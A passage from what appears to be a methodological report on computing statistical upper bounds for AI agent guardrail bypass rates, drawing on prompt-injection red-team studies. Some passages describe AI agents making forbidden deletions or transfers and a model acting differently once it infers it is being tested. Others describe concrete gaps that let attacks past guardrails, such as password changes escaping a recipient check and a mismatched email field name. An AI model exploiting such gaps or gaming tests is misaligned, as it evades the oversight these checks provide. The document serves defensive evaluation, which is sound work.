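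An engineer can sometimes prove properties of fixed code that testing can't establish, such as that a monitor refuses every recipient outside the address book. Littlewood and Strigini favour keeping critical functions in small, separate components partly because this makes such analysis easier. They also warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. If somebody had added the stranger's address to the book, the proof about Ruth's monitor would still hold, but it would no longer guarantee that the monitor refuses the stranger.

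## When attempts are dependent, unequal or chosen by the attacker

The exact formula gives an upper bound of 1.9% for 156 clean attempts, assuming that the attempts are independent and have the same bypass rate. In the test by Aljumaily and colleagues, the 156 attempts were 12 attacks on each of 13 tasks, and attacks on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Other tests break the assumptions because some attack families work better than others, or because the attacker picks each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. Breaking these assumptions can raise the bound, change the quantity it limits, or both.

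### Attempts that share a task

If a task's permissions rule out the harmful call, a second attack on that task will probably fail for the same reason as the first, so it adds little evidence. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes of attempts on the same task are. It is 0 when two attempts on the same task agree no more often than two attempts on different tasks, and 1 when all attempts on a task end the same way.

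With *m* attempts per task, each attempt partly repeats *m* − 1 others. The variance of the measured bypass rate is then 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent attempts. Dividing the number of attempts *n* by this factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Putting the result into the exact formula in place of 156 gives these bounds:

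| Correlation within a task, ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 74 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12% |
| 1 | 13 | 21% |

The last row counts each task once.

The middle rows are approximations because the chance of a clean test depends on more than the variance. At ρ = 0.5, the 12% bound is nearly exact if about a fifth of tasks are vulnerable and attacks on them succeed slightly more than half the time. If success rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is only 7.3%, so the formula's 12% is cautious. In both cases about 21% of tasks would produce a bypass within 12 attempts, but under the beta distribution many of those tasks have low success rates.

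### Where the correlation comes from

A tester can't estimate ρ from a test in which every attempt fails, because the estimate compares the variation between tasks with the variation within them, and such a test has neither. The tester has to take the value from other runs and say so in the report. Runs on the same tasks with a weaker guardrail are a natural choice.

Aljumaily and colleagues' runs with the monitor alone provide estimates of ρ. On the larger model, all 12 attacks on the pressure-report task succeeded and the other 144 attacks failed, so the estimated ρ is 1 and the bound for the layered defence is 21%. On the smaller model, two of the 12 attacks on that task succeeded. The usual estimate of ρ is about 0.09, which gives an effective sample size of 78 and a bound of 3.8%. Both estimates depend on a single task, so a careful report would give the bound for several values of ρ.

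A seemingly small correlation can matter when a test has many attempts per cluster. In a separate measurement with two replies per prompt, Aljumaily and colleagues found a dispersion ratio of 1.24 and described repeated attempts as close to independent. If that ratio is the variance factor above, ρ is 0.24, because *m* − 1 is 1. With the same ρ and 12 attempts per prompt, 156 attempts would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 6.8%.

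Correlations also differ greatly between models. Leong ran 50 prompts ten times each on 29 models and found that the correlation between trials of the same prompt ranged from 0.00 for GPT-5-nano to 0.97 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. At 0.97, 500 trials give about as much information as 51 independent ones, barely more than the number of prompts. In another of Leong's tests, GPT-4o-mini made ten forbidden deletions in 500 trials, all in response to one prompt.

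Repeated trials at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, can return identical text, and those repeats add nothing. Leong counted 25 responses in which a model doubted a claim of authority but deleted the files anyway, and only 12 of them were distinct.

Trials can also cluster by model and by the version of the provider's system that handles them. Leong's interval for the average across models was 4.5 times as wide when it allowed for similarity between trials on the same model. Under one set of conditions, GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another, although both versions used the same model name. A tester whose requests all reached the first version would not have seen the higher rate on the second.

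In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) raises the more extreme possibility that a model infers it is being tested and follows a single policy throughout. The whole test is then one cluster, and more attempts of the same kind can't show how the model behaves outside the test.

### Choosing the denominator

Even without clusters, a tester has to decide what counts as an attempt. The results of *AgentShield*, for example, support several very different bounds depending on that choice. AgentShield adds traps to an agent's tools: fake tools that no legitimate task needs, fake credentials, and lists of approved values for arguments such as account numbers. A call that uses a fake tool, a fake credential or an unapproved value raises an alarm. AgentShield is meant to detect a hijacked agent, so its failures are *evasions*, attacks that succeed without raising an alarm.

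Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, wrote 48 attacks for attackers with three levels of knowledge, from a general suspicion that some defence exists to full knowledge of the design. They planned to run each attack three times in each of three languages on four models, for a total of 1,728 runs. They report no evasions in 858 runs on the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and seven in 864 runs on the open models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. At one point they wrongly describe all 1,728 runs as attempts on commercial models with no evasions.

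| What counts as an attempt | Number | 95% upper bound | What the bound would describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every planned run | 1,728 | 0.17% | Nothing valid, because these runs include the seven evasions |
| Each run on a commercial model | 858 | 0.35% | Undetected successes per run, if all runs are independent |
| Each distinct attack | 48 | 6% | The share of similar attacks that would evade the detector on these models |
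| Each successful attack on GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 7% | The share of successful attacks that the detector misses on that model |

The 0.35% figure for AgentShield partly reflects the models' own resistance to attacks. No attack succeeded in the 429 GPT-5-mini runs, so the detector had no successful attacks to miss. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and the detector caught them all, so 43 is the appropriate denominator for a claim about the detector.

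Even that number may be too generous. Each attack had up to nine runs per model, so the 43 successes could have come from as few as five attacks. If they did, and all runs of the same attack always gave the same result, the bound would be 45%.

The 7% also conflicts with another result on the same model. In the standard test, the detector caught 117 of 129 successful attacks and missed 9.3%. At that miss rate, it would catch 43 independent successes in a row only about 1.5% of the time. The attacks meant to evade the detector were probably easier for it to catch than the standard ones, or their successes were heavily clustered. Either way, 7% isn't a safe figure for other attacks. Rassul and Rashid wrote the evasion attacks by hand and chose them in advance, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by revising them after each alarm.

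### A bound for the weakest family

If attempts are independent but have different bypass rates, the simple bound still holds, but it applies to their average rate. Suppose a tester makes 30 attempts with each of six attack families and records no bypass. Pooling all 180 attempts gives a bound of 1.7% on the average rate across families. The bound for any single family is 9.5%, because it uses only that family's 30 attempts.

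Both bounds can be close to the truth. If one attack family had a bypass rate of 9.5% and the other five never worked, the average would be 1.6%, and the test would still find no bypasses one time in twenty. An attacker who knew which family worked would have a 63% chance of at least one bypass in ten attempts. Using the pooled bound as that attacker's rate would give a chance of at most 15%.

The tester also doesn't have to raise the 9.5% bound to account for there being six families. Whichever family is weakest, its own bound falls below its true rate at most 5% of the time. The highest of the six bounds is at least as high as that one, so it is a valid 95% bound for the weakest family. Lowering it to 1.7% would take 180 clean attempts with every family, or 1,080 in all.

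Families can differ by far more than this example assumes. They did in Yang and colleagues' adaptive test of SkillSonar, and Leong found an even larger gap with GPT-5.5. An attack full of official-sounding commands failed in all 119 trials, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 2.5%. In the same session, the model carried out 84% of calm requests that claimed no authority, and it complied every time the text suggested that others had already agreed.

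The 2.5% was a reasonable upper bound for the first wording, but failed attempts with one family of attacks don't limit the success rate of another. If nobody has tried a family, the data can't rule out a success rate of 100%.

### Attempts that the attacker chooses

For an attacker that learns, let *p*ₜ be the probability that attempt *t* succeeds, given everything that happened before it. The attacker's choices, the feedback and the state of the agent can all affect *p*ₜ, and the tester doesn't know its value. A clean test still puts an upper bound on the sum of these probabilities.

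To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets before each attempt that the guardrail will hold. If it does, the gambler's money grows by a factor of e^*p*ₜ. If a bypass occurs, the gambler loses everything. The money therefore changes on average by a factor of

(1 − *p*ₜ) × e^*p*ₜ,

which is never more than 1, because 1 − *x* is never more than e⁻ˣ. The game never favours the gambler, however the attacker chooses the attempts.

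*Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, applies to any such game in which the player can't go into debt. The chance that the player's money ever reaches *c* times the starting amount is at most 1/*c*. After *t* attempts without a bypass, the gambler holds

£1 × e^(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ).

This reaches £20 when the sum of the probabilities reaches ln 20, or about 3. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the sum reaches 3 before any bypass occurs is at most 1/20. After *n* attempts without a bypass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average of the *p*ₜ was at most 3/*n*.

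For 156 attempts the bound is 1.9%, the same as the rule of three gives. It doesn't require independent attempts, equal success rates or a fixed number of attempts. For example, Leong's adaptive attacker failed in all 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5, so its average chance of success per query was at most 0.33% at this confidence level.

However, the bound covers only the attempts that the attacker made. The next attempt can be almost certain to work even if all the earlier ones failed and their average chance of success was low. In the earlier example, the attacker's chance of success doubles with each attempt, from 1% on the first to 16% on the fifth. The average is 6.2%, but if all five fail, the sixth has a 32% chance of success.

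The same distinction explains how 156 attempts on 13 tasks can give both 1.9% and 21%. Suppose each task has a 20% chance of being one on which attacks always succeed, and attacks never succeed on the others. The first attempt on a task then has a 20% chance of success. If it fails, the task must be one of the safe ones, so the next 11 attempts have no chance. Over 13 tasks the probabilities add up to 2.6. That is an average of 1.7% per attempt, which is below the bound of 1.9%, even though the first attempt on a new task still has a 20% chance of success.

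A weak attacker can also produce a low average against a poor guardrail. Kaur measures the value of a clean result, one with no successful attack, by comparing how often the test would break an unsafe system and a safe one. If an attacker's campaigns succeed against 90% of weak guardrails and 10% of strong ones, a clean campaign is nine times as likely with a strong guardrail as with a weak one. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean attempts to provide as much evidence if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success against a weak guardrail and 0.05% against a strong one. If the attacker succeeds equally often against both kinds of guardrail, even 90% of the time, a clean campaign doesn't help to tell them apart. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would need to run attacks against known weak and strong guardrails to estimate real ones.

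In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use two hypotheses to explain the limits of a passed test. The first is that the system has no *failure mode*, a group of inputs above a chosen size on which its average score falls below a target. The second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failure mode. An auditor who finds no failure mode can reject the second hypothesis, but this does not establish the first.

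They prove that the two questions become the same as the budget grows, provided the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure mode whenever one exists. Random sampling combined with a suitable statistical model can meet this condition, though slowly. A language model that rewrites attacks is not guaranteed to meet it. The minimum group size also matters, because a weakness that affects only one rare kind of message may fall below it, and an attacker can send that kind of message every time.

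### Stopping early and continuing after a bypass

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when the tester watches the results and decides when to stop. Ville's inequality holds at any stopping time, so a tester can end a test with no bypasses when the budget runs out and still use the 3/*n* bound. In the betting argument behind that bound, a single bypass loses all the gambler's money, so the tester can't discard a bypass and start counting again.

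To continue after a bypass, the tester needs a bet that doesn't lose all the money when one occurs. Zhou and colleagues describe several such bets. The simplest compares the probability of each result under two bypass rates. Suppose the tester wants to show that a constant bypass rate is below 1%, and expects it to be about 0.2%. The gambler again starts with £1. Each blocked attack multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%, and each bypass multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or one fifth. If the true rate is 1% or more, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20.

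| Method | Attempts needed with no bypass | Attempts needed with one bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 299 | 473, if the plan allowed one from the start |
| Bet that allows stopping at any time | 373 | 574 |

The bet requires extra attempts, but it lets the tester stop at 373 if no bypass has occurred, or carry on to 574 if one has, without raising the 5% risk of passing a guardrail whose true bypass rate is 1%. The expected rate of 0.2% affects only how quickly the money grows. If it is wrong, the test may take longer, but the 5% limit still holds, provided that the tester chose the expected rate beforehand.

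When the attacker adapts, reaching £20 supports only the weaker conclusion that at least one attempt had less than a 1% chance of success. Other attempts may have had a much higher chance, and the next one may too.

### Counting a whole campaign as one trial

A tester can also count only the outcome of each campaign, without modelling what happens inside it. *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) does this with a method called ToolCert. ToolCert tests how well an agent chooses the right tool when an attacker has added misleading ones; it does not test a guardrail.

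For each user request, a search program picks ten candidates from a pool of 300 tools, and the agent chooses one from the descriptions. The attacker, a language model, adds its own tools to the pool and rewrites them between rounds based on which tool the agent chose. A trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses correctly in every round. Yeon and colleagues calculate the lower end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of successful trials.

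| Attack | No attack | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More appealing descriptions | 92% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Near-copies that crowd out the right tool | 92% | 43% | 20% | 9% |
| Tools that claim higher permissions | 92% | 86% | 78% | 70% |

Like any bound on whole campaigns, this one allows the attacker to learn within a trial but requires it to start afresh in the next. The attacker in SIR kept one library of lessons for all 50 cases, so its later trials would depend on earlier ones.

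The bound applies to average performance, although Yeon and colleagues describe it as a guarantee on worst-case performance. The average covers requests like those in one benchmark, attacks written by a particular model from a fixed template, and set numbers of rounds and added tools. Changing any of these can change the result. In a separate comparison, the lower bound for the first attack fell from 18% with one added tool to 4% with ten. Yeon and colleagues accept that the result must be interpreted relative to the assumed attacker. A stronger attacker could push the true success rate below the bound without contradicting it.

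Whole campaigns can also form clusters. If Ruth's firm ran 59 clean campaigns against its guardrail and they were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per campaign would be 5%. But if the campaigns covered only 13 tasks, their outcomes would probably be correlated, and the firm would again have to estimate an effective sample size.

### Retesting a repaired guardrail

When a test finds bypasses, the developer usually repairs the guardrail and runs the test again. Fokou, for example, added rules and 17 detection patterns to Parallax after early tests exposed gaps, and the score of 277 out of 280 is for the repaired version. The attacks that prompted a repair are no longer a fair sample for measuring how well the repair works.

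Suppose a guardrail lets through ten of 200 attacks and the developer writes ten rules, each of which matches one of them. If the same 200 attacks are rerun, none get through, and the exact formula would give an upper bound of 1.5%. But if the rules match nothing else, about 5% of new attacks of the same kind will still get through. Real repairs often generalize to some new attacks but not all. HARD's gate, for example, stopped some held-out attacks, but a much smaller share than of the attacks it had learned from.

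Held-out cases also become less useful if the developer keeps reusing them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a guardrail on the same 100 held-out attacks, and every version has a true bypass rate of 3%. Each version has about a 5% chance of blocking all 100 attacks. If the versions fail on unrelated cases, the chance that at least one blocks them all is 62%. The usual upper bound of 3.0% doesn't account for the developer picking a version that got a clean result by luck. The developer can divide the 5% error allowance among the 20 versions, which raises the bound to 5.8%, or test the chosen version once on attacks that played no part in the choice.

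The old attacks are still worth keeping to test repairs. Rassul and Rashid traced all seven AgentShield evasions to two gaps: a difference in account number formatting and a field that the check on approved values did not cover. If they closed both gaps, rerunning the 48 attacks could confirm that the repairs worked, but they would need fresh attacks to calculate a new upper bound.

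## Reporting and reading a result of zero bypasses

Two guardrails that stop every attack in the same test get the same upper bound on their bypass rate, even if one of them would fail if someone changed the model. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) reports an experiment on such a pair.

### Two guardrails with the same zero

Yin's agent stores outside content in its memory. A later request from the user leads it to call a tool that can transfer money, send email or delete files. The attacks are planted memories. Yin ran 30 malicious scenarios, each worded 12 ways, for a total of 360 attacks per guardrail, plus 20 legitimate tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, such as the ledger of payments. The main test used the model DeepSeek-chat.

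There are four guardrails. The hardened prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content and to take no high-risk action unless the user explicitly asks for it. The keyword filter looks for words such as "transfer" and "delete". The confirmation gate blocks high-risk calls unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, even if the text contains a claim of confirmation. The argument checks limit recipients, targets and amounts.

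| Guardrail | Model proposed a high-risk call | Attacks succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 33% | 20 of 20 |
| Hardened prompt | 22% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 49% | 20% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 50% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Argument checks | 49% | 7% | 20 of 20 |
| Hardened prompt and keyword filter | 23% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate and argument checks | 50% | 0% | 20 of 20 |

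Both pairs in the last two rows stopped all 360 attacks. If each scenario counts once, the upper bound is 9.5% for both.

The hardened prompt and the confirmation gate reached zero in different ways. Under the hardened prompt, the model often named the harmful tool but left its arguments empty or incomplete, so there was nothing to carry out. Behind the confirmation gate, the model wrote a complete harmful call in about half of the attacks, and the gate blocked it every time. Yin calls the first zero behavioural, because it depends on how this model responds to this prompt. The second is structural, or rule-based, because it depends on a record that neither the model nor the attacker can write to. Persuading the model more effectively therefore doesn't help the attacker.

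Yin let an attacker revise its text over seven rounds in each of the 30 scenarios. By the last round, the attacker had beaten the keyword filter in 83% of them and the argument checks in 30%, but it never beat the hardened prompt or the confirmation gate, so retries did not reveal a difference between the two. Yin then tried to break the hardened prompt with texts that demanded complete arguments, and failed. Yin predicts that a stronger attacker would succeed, but this experiment did not show that.

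*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for the prediction. It describes an attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from chat models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

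The confirmation gate's result of zero bypasses also calls for some caution. The gate's code refuses any call without a recorded confirmation, and it refused every attack, so none of the attacks can have come with one. The legitimate tasks presumably did. The test therefore doesn't measure how often real users would confirm an attacker's action by mistake. Yin cites a test of a similar gate in which attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when a tenth of the confirmations were forged.

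### The same guardrails on another benchmark

Yin repeated the comparison on AgentDojo's full banking suite. Combining 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four types of attack gave 576 runs per guardrail. For this test, the confirmation gate used a list of six approved bank accounts.

| Guardrail | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 (4.3%) | 86.6% |
| Hardened-prompt stack | 11 (1.9%) | 87.7% |
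| Rule-based stack | 3 (0.5%) | 79.7% |
| AgentDojo's own tool filter | 0 | 25.0% |

The result of zero behavioural bypasses did not hold outside the home-made test, as Yin had predicted. But the hardened prompt's severe loss of usefulness also disappeared, so its failure on all 20 legitimate tasks was specific to that test.

The rule-based stack did not stay at zero either. Its three bypasses were all password changes. The gate classed these as high-risk but decided whether to allow them by comparing the recipient with its approved list. A password change has no recipient, so the gate let it through. Yin found a second gap that had caused no recorded bypass. The gate looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the email tool's field is named "recipients", so the gate never checked an email address.

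Yin maintains that the rules' result of zero bypasses holds within the domain they were designed for. That claim can be tested only if the developer writes down the domain before the test. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss any bypass as outside it. The difference between three and 11 successes could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.056), and the rules made no detectable difference in AgentDojo's other three suites.

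Closing such gaps can block legitimate work. In the travel suite, Yin added the missing field names, and the gate then blocked one attack and 28 legitimate emails to the user's wife. With a stricter version that refused any high-risk call without a recognisable recipient, the agent completed 54.6% of tasks, compared with 76.4% with no guardrail.

AgentDojo's official checks also missed 11 attacks that had sent or redirected money to the attacker's account. Yin puts the miss rate at 11 of 75, so the checks' sensitivity is about 85%. The gate refuses transfers to that account, so the missed attacks probably occurred mostly under other guardrails. Nobody can verify this run by run, because a logging fault destroyed the detailed traces for the rule-based stack.

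One person developed the theory, built the guardrails and wrote most of the attacks. Most of the evidence comes from one model, DeepSeek-chat, although Llama 3.1 8B produced the same pair of zeros on the fixed attacks. The study explains the difference between the two kinds of zero well, but it is too narrow to show how often either kind fails.

### What more attempts add when the rules are fixed

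Repeating a call adds almost nothing to a test of a deterministic monitor, but a new call tests whether the rules are complete.

For example, the monitor in Leong's sandbox allowed deletions in only one folder, and models made 83 attempts to delete something outside it. In 49 of these, the path itself led out of the folder. The other 34 used a link inside the folder that pointed outside it. An older version of the monitor, which read only the text of the path, would have allowed all 34. The tested version followed the link first and refused them. Nine scripted paths, run without any model, exposed the older version's fault. Thousands more attempts using paths that themselves led out of the folder would not have exposed it.

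The number of attacks in a test can be misleading for the same reason. Leong lists another 473 attacks, but 440 of them never reached the monitor and were automatically logged as failures. The remaining 33 exposed a real fault in the freshness check, which accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues more generally that a test with a declared range of events and a record of its failures can be more informative than a larger one that reports only an average.

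A proof can cover every possible input, but only for the property it states. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) claims that its gate blocks a known forbidden step on every run where the rule applies, but this claim doesn't cover steps that nobody listed. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves that an agent can have one security property and lack another. One of its examples, an automatic replier, meets the definition of security but not the definition of integrity, because it can use a tool twice when the plan calls for one use.

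Yin's two gaps show how a gate can fail even with a proof. A proof that the gate refuses every unlisted recipient would not have stopped the password changes, because they have no recipient. It would not have prevented the email gap either, because the code looked for the wrong field name and so did not do what the proof assumed.

### What a report should state

Suppose the company that supplies Ruth's assistant advertises that "our guardrail blocks all attacks". To judge that claim, Ruth would need roughly the following information. The entries are invented.

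| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guardrail and model | Version of the rules, version of the model, dates of the test |
| Attacker's knowledge and feedback | Knew the rules and saw the reason for every refusal |
| Budget | Up to 50 attempts per campaign |
| Attack families | False claims of approval and disguise as a routine step, all aimed at sending a file outside the firm |
| Attempts that reached the guardrail | The assistant proposed the attacker's call in 410 of 3,000 attempts, spread over 52 of 60 campaigns |
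| Clusters | 60 different tasks with one campaign each, and an attacker that started afresh every time |
| Stopping rule | 60 campaigns, fixed in advance |
| Scorer sensitivity | Recorded 45 of 50 scripted bypasses (90%) |
| Rate without the guardrail | 41 of 60 campaigns succeeded |
| Benign completion | 92 of 100 tasks, against 95 without the guardrail |
| Result, bound and method | No bypass in 60 campaigns; exact one-sided 95% bound of 4.9%, divided by 0.9 to give 5.4% |

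The supplier could then replace the slogan with a sentence that these data support:

> An attacker who knew our rules ran 60 campaigns of up to 50 attempts each and never got the assistant to send a file outside the firm. At 95% confidence, fewer than 5.4% of such campaigns would succeed. In our test without the guardrail, 68% succeeded.

The bound in this sentence assumes that the scorer's 90% is exact, and it applies to the assistant and the guardrail together. For the guardrail alone, only the 52 campaigns in which it had something to refuse count, which raises the bound to 6.2%. Neither figure covers an attacker who wants the timber to arrive on the wrong day, because no campaign had that goal.

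*What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) recommends reporting separately whether the agent saw the attack and what it did next, so that an unseen attack doesn't count as resistance. For the attacker's budget, *AutoPI* (2026) reports success as a function of the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends reporting the number of separate searches, and counting the model calls used to write attacks separately from those used to score them. These calls are part of the attacker's effort even though they never pass through the guardrail.

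The upper bound can be much higher when responses are clustered. In one of Leong's tests, none of the 10,245 responses contained a forbidden call. If they were independent, the upper bound would be 0.03%. But they came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, so Leong gives a bound of 4.0% and warns that even the 74 are not independent. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial, just as each campaign is one trial in the supplier's table.

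If no attack succeeds even without the guardrail, the report should say why. Narisetty and colleagues recorded no successful attacks under any condition in the simulated office, and they checked a trace to rule out a broken harness. The model had read the planted instruction and ignored it. They attribute this to the user's request, which only asked for a summary. In the banking and Slack tasks, the agent was already sending money or posting messages, and the attacker's action could accompany the user's.

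A tester who compares guardrails should measure the scorer's sensitivity for each one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems. A scorer that is right in 80% of cases on both systems gives an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second.

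### How much harm a bypass does

An attack success rate counts a wrong delivery date and a stolen payroll file equally. Aljumaily and colleagues instead use a harm score that rates the worst action each attack achieved, up to ten points for sending out confidential data. The compromised model averaged 0.69 behind the task-bound monitor, which fits three successful tasks out of 13 at three points each.

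Like a bypass rate, an average harm score can hide how severe individual bypasses were. Harm would also average about 0.69 if 7% of attacks sent out confidential data and the rest did nothing, which most firms would consider much worse. The number of bypasses at each level of severity is more useful.

When a test finds no bypasses, the severity of a possible bypass determines how low the bound has to be. Suppose a wrong delivery date costs Ruth's firm £200 and a leaked payroll file costs £50,000. If the 5.4% bound applied to both, the expected loss per campaign would be at most about £11 for the delivery date and £2,700 for the payroll file. The firm might accept the first risk but ask for a much longer test before accepting the second.

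### When a result expires

A result of zero bypasses describes the model that the provider was running at the time of the test. Leong calls such measurements "deployment snapshots". In July 2026, Leong recorded no forbidden deletions by GPT-5.2 in about 150 trials, which gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the rate. The rate was 24.2% on 14 August and 9.3% two days later. Leong's comparisons over time also differ in scripts, wording or campaigns, so the provider may not have changed anything. Still, a customer who relied on the July bound in August would have badly underestimated the rate.

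A result of zero bypasses against last year's attacker can become outdated even if the guardrail stays the same, because attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's new model Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. The attack method also matters. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, an existing attack tool broke two, while an adaptive attacker with a budget of 25 queries broke six.

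Results for rule-based guardrails stay valid longer in one respect, because the code refuses the same calls until somebody edits it. But a developer may add a tool that no existing rule fits, just as Yin's gate had no suitable rule for password changes, and a new entry in the address book changes what the rules allow. A developer can rerun a list of scripted calls with little effort after each such change. Any result that depends on the model's behaviour needs a new round of attacks, so a report should give the date of the test and name the changes that would invalidate the result.

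### Whether the bound is a deployment risk

Ruth wants to know how likely her firm is to lose its payroll file, and the supplier may be tempted to answer with the 5.4% figure. That answer has some merit, because firms need some number to make decisions, and an attacker who knows the rules and sees every refusal is stronger than most strangers who send email.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which a clean test puts an upper limit on the risk in deployment. The paper is about dangerous tasks that an agent completes in several steps, not guardrails, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten trials at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts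 at single steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the same results support that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

Both figures hold even if the agent adapts, as long as its chance of passing a step is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the test doesn't check it. The assumption has to hold in every situation, not just on average. If 5% of campaigns succeed at every step and the rest at none, an attack with two steps succeeds 5% of the time, whereas multiplying the average rates would give 0.25%.

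One argument against the label is that the supplier picked the 60 tasks and two attack families by hand, so they are not a sample of what strangers will send. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates something beyond the test only if the tester has defined what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how often, and what resources they can use. They also note that red teaming can serve as an existence proof, which requires no such definitions. This works for a bypass, since one example proves that the guardrail can fail, but not for a result of zero bypasses.

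For guardrails, the second argument is stronger. An attacker looks for situations where an attack is more likely to succeed than it was in the test, so the transport assumption is least reliable where Ruth most needs it. The 5.4% is better described as a bound for the tested attacker. The supplier can still give a separate estimate of the risk, with its assumptions stated. For example, if a tenth of the campaigns against the firm used untested methods and all of those succeeded, the earlier formula for untested families would put the risk per campaign as high as about 15%, two thirds of which would come from the assumed tenth.
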